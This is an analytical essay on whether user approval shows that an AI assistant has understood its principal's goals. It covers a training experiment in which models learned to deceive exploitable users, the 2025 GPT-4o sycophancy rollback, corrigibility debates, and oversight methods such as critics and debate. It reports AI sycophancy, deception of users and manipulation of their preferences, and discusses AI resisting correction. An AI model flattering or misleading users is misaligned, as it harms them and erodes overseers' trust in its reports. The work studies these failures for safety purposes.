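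Most of these failures don't come from misreading the user's goal. An assistant that lies about a flight may know that the user wants to travel. But some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they replied, and they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misdescribing the user's situation. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. If it did here, training on approval had taught the model a false picture of what its users needed, and their approval would have confirmed it.

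The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward it. Descriptions that marked some users as gullible also made the model's task easier, although the team found the same effect without directly telling the model who was gullible. Similar behaviour emerged in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these were small by later standards. The experiment does show that a small group of users with exploitable ratings can be enough to produce bad behaviour, and that a developer who relies on averages may not notice.

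### The GPT-4o update

The commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had gone beyond flattery by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

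According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

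This was an early assessment by OpenAI, the company responsible for the update. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the assessment can't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI said only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

The failure of the checks before release is better documented. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version, using ratings, direct preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

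The user trial was a weak check because, like the training, it relied on people's ratings. If those ratings favour agreement, training on them makes a model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in the trial. The testers instead compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had specifically warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that it had won the trial because users came back more often. If that is right, managers knew about the problem and put user ratings first, which is a different failure from having no test that could detect it.

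An earlier sign that users' enthusiasm was unreliable appears in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which describes emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received that March. The senders described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. A user's rating could hardly express more confidence that the agent had understood, but the article treats the emails as an early sign that the chatbot was destabilising some people.

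OpenAI found the fault within days, partly by monitoring what users said, which is some evidence in favour of feedback. But the flattery was crude enough that many people recognised it after seeing it across several conversations. A model that had become agreeable in less obvious ways might have passed the same trial without a backlash.

### What OpenAI said it would change

The company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would change how it used feedback, to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

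OpenAI described ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it didn't say it would stop training on them. This fits the Bayesian example, in which a complaint was more informative than praise, and suggests that a developer might safely learn more from users' complaints than from their approval. But complaints can also mislead, since users in the booking experiment gave a thumbs-down to an assistant that honestly reported an error.

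Measuring satisfaction later should help with some errors, since a traveller who has arrived at the airport knows whether she has a flight. It helps less with credence attributes. The woman in Lisbon would still have given the hotel five stars a month later.

These were one company's commitments in the spring of 2025, and commercial pressure continued to favour models that please users. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities, although it had also introduced stricter safeguards. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) after the rollback described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix short of substantial changes to how developers train models.

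General tests for sycophancy are better than none, but a good score offers limited reassurance. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to mislead particular kinds of people in particular situations, which the standard tests didn't include. They recommend looking for such behaviour in the model's responses to the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Outside researchers usually can't do this, because only the developer has those conversations.

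## Does unreliable approval undermine the case for correctable AI?

A developer who stopped training on ratings could still build an AI that misreads people, even if it sincerely tries to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes out to buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. He still counts this AI as intent-aligned, and considers such mistakes a much less urgent problem than wrong motives.

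One reason to agree with him is that people can correct a helpful AI. For example, a principal who is brought apples can say he wanted oranges and get oranges next time. But the woman in Lisbon saw nothing to correct. If people often approve of agents that have misread them, the ability to correct an AI is a weaker reason not to worry.

### Why a mistaken AI might accept correction

Christiano set out the argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible AI, in his broad sense, helps its principal find out whether they built the right AI, fix any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

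The argument relies on some preferences being much easier to predict than others. An AI that is wrong about its principal's taste in fruit can still predict that he wants it to switch off when he presses the off button, to be honest with him, and to understand him better. An AI trying to do what he wants will therefore help him correct it.

An AI that pursued a slightly wrong copy of its principal's values as its own would cooperate only while this served the copy, and would have a reason to stop the principal from changing it. Even a small error could make them adversaries. A corrigible AI would help to reduce the error, and would prefer to build successors that understood the principal better. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers only have to get the AI close enough that it can correct the remaining errors with their help.

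He presents this as an informal argument and concedes that some small changes to an AI would take it out of the basin. He also discusses an objection he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people but behave in extreme ways later.

Later writers have made similar proposals. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argued for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose central goal is to do what its principal means and to check with them. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he thought that this would be harder than he had expected but that developers were more likely to try it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that AIs that follow instructions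 safely can tolerate more error in their motives than AIs with long-term goals of their own. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he points out that sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would plainly contradict most reasonable instructions.

That is a good reason to expect an instruction-following AI to avoid gross misbehaviour even if it understands its principal poorly. It is less reassuring in the Lisbon case, because a hotel on a hill contradicted none of the woman's instructions.

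### What has to happen before anyone corrects a mistake

Even if an AI accepts every correction, someone still has to offer one. The mistake must leave a sign, and the principal must recognise that sign and act on it before the mistake does lasting damage.

| What has to happen | In Lisbon | What studies of satisfaction add |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake leaves a sign | The father stayed in after dinner | Some harm shows only in a comparison with other people, as with the debriefed burns patients |
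| The principal recognises the mistake | The woman put it down to his age | People often miss a swapped choice, or call sycophantic advice objective |
| The principal acts on it | She would have, if she had known | Clients who gain from an error may keep quiet, and dissatisfied users may just leave |
| There is still time | The trip was soon over | Students rated their calculus professors before taking the later courses |

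Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of misreadings leave a sign, principals recognise half of those misreadings, they report 90% of the ones they recognise, and 90% of the reports come in time. The share of misreadings that get corrected is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%. If principals recognise only a tenth instead of half, the share falls to about 6%. Both figures are for an AI that always accepts correction, so making it more willing to do so can't raise them.

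The studies of satisfaction mainly cast doubt on whether principals recognise mistakes. They provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would accept a correction, which is mostly what Christiano's argument is about. They also tend to overstate the problem for a corrigible AI, because few of the agents studied were trying to help people find the agents' mistakes.

### Approval as a target, a test and a standard

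Developers can train an AI to win approval, use approval to find its mistakes, or define success as approval. Training on approval threatens the case for correctable AI from the start, because it may produce an AI that isn't trying to help. If developers build one that does try to help, they still have to find its mistakes, and the numbers above show what happens when approval is their only way to find them.

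Whether defining success as approval is really the worst of these ideas depends on whose approval counts and when. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after a few hours' thought, perhaps with assistants and the benefit of hindsight, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. This standard would have helped in Lisbon. The woman gave the hotel five stars, but if she had spent an hour considering her father's knees and the alternatives, she would presumably have chosen the hotel by the river.

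How Hugh would rate actions also matters. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out better and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead give 0.995 to a detour, 1 to a safe crossing and 0 to a collapse. Arthur would then take the detour, because the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99.

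Christiano expects this kind of agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would do mediocre work but wouldn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano thinks someone would soon notice the mistake, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it.

But Arthur has to predict Hugh's considered rating, and he can get it wrong. An assistant that thinks the woman is travelling for the sights will also predict that, on reflection, she would praise the terrace. Her five stars would then seem to confirm the prediction. Christiano doubts that ignorance of what people approve of will be a serious problem, because he expects sophisticated AI to be good at prediction. His argument is more convincing for preferences that most people share than for one person's unspoken reason for a trip.

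The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes defends part of the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), although he rejects IDA, the training method that Christiano proposed for building such agents. An AI that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If it instead judges each plan by what the person would think of it now, a plan to brainwash them scores low. Byrnes compares this to human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking well of him, because he imagines the friend being appalled by the plan.

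Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this. Since no person could inspect every plan, the AI would need a learned substitute for the human judge, and he leaves open what happens when the substitute and the person disagree. A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what was good. Real approval can't correct it when the principal doesn't see the mistake.

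### What a sincere agent has in its favour

Sincerity still affects how much approval is worth as evidence. An assistant trained on ratings may learn to hide errors its principal would otherwise notice, but a sincere one has no reason to, so approval remains modest evidence that it understood the principal's goals.

A sincere agent can also explain itself. In a discussion below Armstrong (2018), *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggested asking an AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said it was trying to change his beliefs, he could tell it this was a mistake. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, so it would need increasingly elaborate lies to avoid being caught.

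The same approach could have worked in Lisbon, because the woman knew why she was travelling. If the assistant had told her before booking that it chose the hotel for the sights, she could have corrected it. People can check a stated reason against their own wishes much more easily than they can compare a result with an alternative they never see.

Principals may also get many chances to notice a mistake. If they had an independent 6% chance of correcting it on each task, they would have about a 71% chance of correcting it within 20 tasks. But if the same blind spot hides the mistake on every task, the extra tasks don't help.

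The agent can ask what its principal wants even if she hasn't complained. Christiano says an aligned AI should decide whether to ask by considering how important the choice is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the wrong hotel would be as bad for the woman as losing 200 euros, and a question would be as annoying as losing 5 euros. An assistant that sees a 10% chance that it has misread her expects the equivalent of a 20-euro loss if it stays silent, so it asks. If it sees only a 1% chance, the expected loss is 2 euros, so it doesn't ask.

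An agent that follows this rule asks when it is uncertain, but misreading a goal is most dangerous when the agent is confident in its mistake. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult him even if it already knows what he wants. This would catch some confident mistakes, though the questions would usually turn out to be unnecessary.

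### Mistakes that sincerity does not reveal

An agent can become confidently wrong by learning from approval in good faith. Suppose the Lisbon assistant starts out thinking the woman is equally likely to be travelling to see the sights or for her father's company. It expects her to approve 90% of the time if it has understood her and 60% if it hasn't. Each time she approves of a sightseeing trip, it multiplies the odds that she travels for the sights by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. After five approvals, it is about 88% sure that she does.

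The assistant wrongly assumes that she would notice a misreading. If she is as likely to approve of a trip with a hidden error as of one that suits her, her approval should leave the estimate at 50%. This mistake would make the assistant less likely to ask, even though it never tried to win a rating. The basin of attraction works only if feedback tends to push the AI towards what the principal wants, and here the feedback pushes it away.

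A more capable assistant should misread its principals less often, but its remaining errors may be harder to see. Suppose an assistant misreads its principals on 20 tasks in 100, with 10 hidden errors and 10 visible ones. A better version eliminates 9 of the visible errors and 3 of the hidden ones. It misreads them on only 8 tasks, but 7 of those errors are hidden. Its principals are much better off, unless they respond by giving it more important work and checking it less. A more capable assistant could also be better at working out people's unstated reasons, and so might eliminate the hidden errors as fast as the visible ones.

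Honest answers don't always help, either. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described in a reply to Christiano an AI that honestly believes its user should hold a certain value and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. Its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and its effort to make the arguments easy to follow also makes them very persuasive. The user asks many questions, gets an honest answer to each and notices nothing wrong, but ends up with a mistaken value. Dai added that the same could happen with a factual belief or a strategy.

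If the AI then defers to the user's new values, correcting it won't bring back the old ones, because the user will now correct it toward the new ones. Christiano agreed that the AI should defer to the current user, and that the AI or anything else could change the user's values. He wanted an AI that influences those values in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if they had reflected alone. He didn't expect it to eliminate moral error.

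Dai worried that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that small misunderstandings about this could accumulate. He asked for an AI that is as competent at philosophy as it is at science and persuasion. Christiano accepted that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems, but regarded them as a significantly lower priority. Neither claimed that users would catch such mistakes, so they disagreed mostly about how much the mistakes matter.

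Dai raised a different difficulty in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025). People aren't very good at strategy or philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept corrections from people who were wrong about important matters. He finds it hard to see how to justify this to an AI that is more competent than they are. Such corrections can make things worse, even if the principal gives them in time and the AI follows them exactly. This doesn't show that AIs should ignore people, because an AI may be wrong to think it is more competent, and one that acted on this belief would be much harder to correct.

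### Can an agent misread a principal who endorses the result?

All this assumes there is a fact about what the principal wants, independent of what she approves of. Someone might object that if the woman loved her hotel, the assistant gave her what she wanted, and nobody else is entitled to say it misread her.

The objection is right about some cases. If she had no settled reason for the trip, there was nothing for the agent to misread. She might also have preferred the terrace even if she had known about the hotel by the river. But she wanted evenings with her father, and her five stars show only that she was pleased with the hotel without knowing what she had missed by staying there.

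Endorsement can also be better evidence of some kinds of alignment than of others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. The Lisbon assistant followed the woman's instructions. Her rating was some evidence that she liked terraces, but weak evidence about what she had intended or what was good for her.

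In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that a person's life goes well when she is happy with it, provided that her happiness is informed and autonomous. Missing information matters if it would change how she feels. By this test, the woman's satisfaction does not count if she would have been upset to learn that her father could have gone out with her. If she would not have minded, she lost little on Sumner's account, although the assistant may still have been wrong about why she was going.

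Sumner requires autonomy as well as information because people can learn to be content with very little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. He illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Amartya Sen discussed a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't think their condition was unhealthy until a government programme taught them that it was. In these cases, a lack of complaints was poor evidence that people had what they needed.

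Users of AI systems could adapt in a milder way. Someone who has only ever had shallow advice may stop expecting better and rate it highly. She could stay satisfied even after learning about the alternatives, if she had lost interest in them. An assistant that took her current preferences as final would then understand what she wants now but fail her by the standard she once had.

### When the AI changes what people want

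Judging whether an AI has served someone well is even harder if the AI changed their preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want.

Suppose a woman will take five trips with her father. At first, she values a trip centered on evenings together at 10 and a sightseeing trip at 4. If the assistant books a sightseeing trip first, she acquires a taste for sightseeing and from then on values those trips at 12 and evening trips at 2.

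| What the assistant books | By her values at the time of each trip | By her original values | By her changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trips built around evenings | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Five sightseeing trips | 4 + 4 × 12 = 52 | 20 | 60 |

An assistant that maximises the sum of her satisfaction on each of the five trips would choose sightseeing, which scores higher only because it changes her. By the end she would sincerely endorse the result. Judging by her original values avoids this problem, but it would also count against an assistant that had helped her learn to love something new, even if she was glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious.

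### The risk of paternalism

If satisfaction can be uninformed or adaptive, an AI might conclude that it knows better than its principal. It could book the hotel by the river against the woman's instructions, on the grounds that she would agree if she thought about it. That would be paternalistic even if the AI were right about her. It could also be wrong, because its idea of her informed preferences is another guess about what she wants.

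Armstrong shows how hard it is to avoid such guesses with the example of a valet who helps an ageing billionaire write his will. The billionaire wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews, and says he cares only about who was kind. The valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery. The valet could coax him into admitting this, select photographs that reflect it, or ignore it. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet must also choose whether to serve him as he is now, as he was, or as he wrongly remembers being.

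Armstrong concludes that an AI would have to work out what people really value before it could be corrigible in a strong sense, and that corrigibility would then add little. He still considers weaker forms useful in the meantime. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that corrigibility depends on the AI's motives as well as on the outcome. He thought that an AI that saw several ways of persuading the billionaire would ideally describe them to him and ask him which he would endorse.

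Shah's suggestion also shows how an assistant can doubt a principal's approval without overruling her. It could tell the woman that the old town is steep, mention the hotel by the river and let her choose. If she still picks the terrace, the assistant should book it. If it overrode her, she would probably notice and complain, so paternalism may be easier to correct than a misunderstanding that leaves her satisfied. But she can't be relied on to complain if the assistant has first talked her into agreeing.

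## What reveals a misread goal better than approval?

The woman in Lisbon gave five stars because she couldn't see her assistant's mistake. A better method than approval must distinguish an agent that understood its principal from one that misread her without her noticing.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

The smallest change is to ask for the same rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. They argue that a shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating the purchase she expects, and that the chatbot's claims shape that expectation. If it falsely tells her that a television has an 8K screen, her rating goes up.

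One remedy is to have another AI model simulate what happens after someone buys a television with a chatbot's help, and to collect the evaluator's rating only after they have seen the result. If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't make the television look better in the simulation by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models both ways, using a larger model in place of human raters. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two resulting chatbots. Each person had an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. True utility in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of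 the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received indistinguishable immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a shopper's immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase met her needs.

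The second rating was informative because the researchers told buyers the one fact that mattered, but nobody would have told the woman in Lisbon about the hotel by the river. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns some of what followed, from oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator learns all the relevant information. Only something close to oracle hindsight would have changed the woman's rating. The developer also has to decide which consequences to simulate, and a simulation that covered the terrace but not her father's knees would repeat the assistant's mistake. The chatbot in this experiment misled shoppers about products but did not misread what they wanted, so the result is evidence about hidden errors in general rather than misread goals.

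### Asking what happened

Hospitals changed what they asked patients as well as when they asked it. According to *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, early patient surveys aimed to keep patients satisfied, and by the 1990s the surveys were clearly neither very sensitive nor very useful for improving care. Survey designers began asking patients to report what had happened. *Routine patient surveys* gives an example of these newer questions: "Did the surgeon inform you about potential risks?" A patient who expected little from her surgeon may be happy with what he told her and still answer no.

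The Picker questionnaire, which American hospitals have used since 1987, asks patients about specific parts of their care. For example, the version in *Online assessment of patients' views on hospital performances* asks whether they had a choice of admission dates. According to *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*, the current short form turns each answer into a "problem score", which records only whether there was a problem. A hospital can act more easily on a report that nobody explained the risks than on an average rating of 3.8 out of 5.

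A user of an AI system could answer similar questions, such as whether the assistant asked why she was travelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of assistants that understood their principals asked this, compared with 30% of those that misread them, whether or not the error was visible. If the chance of a misread goal was 20% beforehand, a "no" raises it to about 37% and a "yes" lowers it to about 10%. That single "yes" lowers the estimate slightly more than any number of approvals from friends with a shared blind spot, which could not bring it below 11%.

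The respondent's outlook also affects these reports. *Impacts of patient characteristics on hospital care experience in 34,000 Swedish patients* notes that reported experiences, like satisfaction, vary with age, health and social position. An assistant trained on the answers could also learn to ask about the purpose of a trip and ignore the reply. It is safer to ask the woman about the result, such as whether her father went out with her after dinner, but only someone who already knew the purpose of the trip would think of that question. She could have written the question down herself before she left.

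### Testing the agent on a goal fixed in advance

Researchers who study medical care have a similar difficulty, because they often don't know what was wrong with the patient. *Simulated patients and their reality* describes how this held back early research in India. If a doctor misdiagnosed a patient, researchers couldn't compare the care given with the care needed.

Standardised patients solve this because researchers choose the illness first. They then train local people to present it in the same way to many providers, who don't know which patients are real. After each visit, the actors use a structured form to record what the provider did. Sending auditors to financial advisers is the same idea. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) reports growing use of the method in poorer countries. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis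 diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) draws on 3,086 such visits for tuberculosis alone.

*Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in rural India that used test patients. Most private providers had no medical qualification but recommended the correct treatment as often as public ones did. Doctors who worked in both sectors gave better care in their private clinics, and sicker or more demanding patients can't explain the difference because the case was the same each time. Higher prices went with correct treatment, but also with unnecessary treatment. A real patient could hardly have told which he was paying for, but the researchers could because they had chosen the illness that the test patients presented.

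To test an AI assistant, someone could write down in advance that a traveller wants to spend evenings with their father, who has bad knees. The opening request would mention only a central hotel for under 600 euros, and the assistant would learn the rest if it asked. The tester would score the booking against the written goal, without using anyone's satisfaction as a measure. The fixed lists of facilities in *TREK* and the assigned requirements in the shopping experiment are simple versions of this method.

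Such a test can estimate how often an assistant misreads travellers of a certain kind, but it can't show whether the assistant misread this traveller. It covers only the goals testers think of, and an assistant that recognises the test may take more care than usual.

Known answers can also show how well principals spot mistakes, which we need to know to interpret a run of good ratings. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. If an output had a 20% chance of being wrong, an expert's agreement would lower that chance to 13% and an objection would raise it to 52%. These figures are close to the 14% and 50% in the invented hotel example. But planted errors may be easier or harder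 to spot than those a system makes on its own, and these experts were not judging whether an agent had misread their goals.

### Choosing cases on which two readings disagree

An assistant can please its principal for years without understanding her if the choices it faces are easy. Suppose it is unclear whether a traveller values an hour saved at 20 dollars or at 60. A flight that is both cheaper and shorter suits her either way, so her approval of it doesn't show whether the assistant knows which value is right. A flight that is an hour shorter but costs 40 dollars more is a better test, because an assistant that assumes the wrong value will make the wrong choice. If an hour is worth 20 dollars to her, the shorter flight leaves her 20 dollars worse off (20 − 40), and if it is worth 60, she gains 20 (60 − 40).

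Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how to build a short test from such cases, which they compare to a driving test. They describe each option by a list of features φ, such as its price and duration, and assume that the agent scores options by giving each feature a weight. If the person prefers option A to option B, an agent with weights w agrees only if

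w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

A's advantages over B must outweigh its disadvantages under the agent's weights. Each question rules out the weights that would give the wrong answer, and the tester can drop any question that rules out no additional weights.

Suppose the traveller values an hour at 60 dollars, and the only faster flights save an hour for an extra 10, 40 or 100 dollars. She would pay 10 or 40 but not 100. An assistant that would pay 40 but not 100 must value an hour at between those amounts. It would therefore also pay 10, so the tester only needs to ask about the other two flights. An assistant that values an hour at 90 dollars rightly passes, because it chooses as she would among these flights. But if an airline introduces a flight that saves an hour for an extra 75 dollars, the assistant will book it when she would have refused.

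Brown and colleagues proved that two test environments can be enough to cover an infinite family of situations, but only if the tester can design those environments freely and see everything the agent would do in them. In a driving simulation with an artificial person whose preferences followed a formula, their best tests classified every set of weights correctly, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

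The proofs assume that the agent always does what its weights favour. The tester also needs the agent's answers to reflect those weights, and an agent that knew which answers she wanted could pass by giving them even if its weights favoured something else. Asking about the agent's preferences is more conclusive than watching its choices, because an agent that was indifferent between two flights might take the right one by luck.

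Brown and colleagues think their biggest assumption is that the person and the agent describe options by the same features. If the Lisbon assistant compares hotels only by price, view and distance from the centre, it may agree with the woman on every question about those features and still send her father up the hill. Brown and colleagues point to research on robots that notice when a person's choices don't fit any combination of the features they know, and then ask what is missing. That would help if the woman had made a choice that revealed the missing feature.

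### Having the agent state the goal and predict choices

In theory, the fastest way to learn an agent's weights is to ask for them, and Brown and colleagues treat this as the simplest case. An AI assistant may have no list of weights to report, but it can write down what it thinks the goal is before it acts. The woman in Lisbon could then have corrected its assumption that she was going for the sights.

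An assistant's written statement of a traveler's goal can be too vague to be wrong. For example, "You want a memorable trip" fits whichever hotel she prefers. Predictions about her choices are easier to check. The assistant could predict which hotel she would choose from each of several pairs, and she could then choose without seeing the predictions.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assistant has misread the principal's goal, and we test it by having it predict her choices between pairs of options. If the pairs separate the two readings, an assistant that understands her might predict 90% of her choices correctly, and one that has misread her 50%. Five correct predictions in a row would then lower the chance of a misread goal to about 1.3%. If the pairs are so easy that both kinds of assistant get 90% right, the same five predictions would leave the chance at 20%. A high score therefore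 means little until we know that an assistant with a plausible misreading would have done worse.

An agent may also describe a goal correctly but not act on it. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* refers to a large "know-do gap" between what health providers know and what they do for patients, which is why its researchers sent actors instead of relying on what providers said. The woman should therefore check that the statement matches her wishes and that the booking matches the statement. She should also write down her own reason for the trip before reading the assistant's version, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made.

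Both checks take up her time and depend on her having a settled goal. If she is still working out what she wants, her choices may contradict each other, and a prediction could fail because she changed her mind.

### Getting a critic's help before judging

People sometimes miss an error because they don't know where to look. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in answers by writing critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises their results: larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise. It also describes research from 2025 in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

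McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to real training data at OpenAI. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4 to point the bugs out. The model caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

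The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that an annotator had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second annotators who reviewed answers called flawless without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that annotators had approved answers containing errors, though the comparison exaggerates what the critique added, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had faulted. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism. The critic invented bugs more often than people did, though people working with its help invented fewer than it did alone.

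Later experiments suggest that what the helper shows people matters a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some raters used an AI fact-checker that could show its search results and quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The figures below are for the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

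| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict led them to accept its mistakes. Once raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and adding the reasoning and verdict reduced it.

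A critic can also argue against the agent directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading AI arguments. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one claim, which might be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A principal who hears only her agent's explanation of its own work is in the same position as the people with a single adviser. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the gain comes from the low starting point. A one-round debate between two versions of Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did not improve raters' accuracy.

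Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. A second AI is therefore not a reliable substitute for the principal as a judge.

Sharing one critic can make judges less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people rating one paper is weak evidence, but we would expect closer agreement if the critique determined which points everyone considered. When the AI reviewed its own critique, it gave itself 8 and found no faults.

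Experts in the *EduPanel* study kept most of their ratings after seeing AI output, but they changed them about as often when the output contained planted errors (21% of ratings) as when it was correct (17%).

All these critics were looking for mistakes of fact, reasoning or code. A critic has to know the goal to notice that it was misread. One that sees only the woman's request will probably assume, as the assistant did, that she is going for the sights. It can still help by raising facts whose importance only she can judge, such as the steep hill.

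### Comparing alternatives without knowing who made them

The woman judged one hotel by itself. Showing her two, without saying which the assistant preferred, would have let her compare them without its recommendation influencing her. McAleese and colleagues used blind comparisons throughout their study, showing contractors four critiques of the same code without saying who or what had written them. They found that people rated more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks. Contractors who rated their own critiques alongside the AI's usually scored their own higher than independent raters did, which is some evidence that knowing the source affects ratings.

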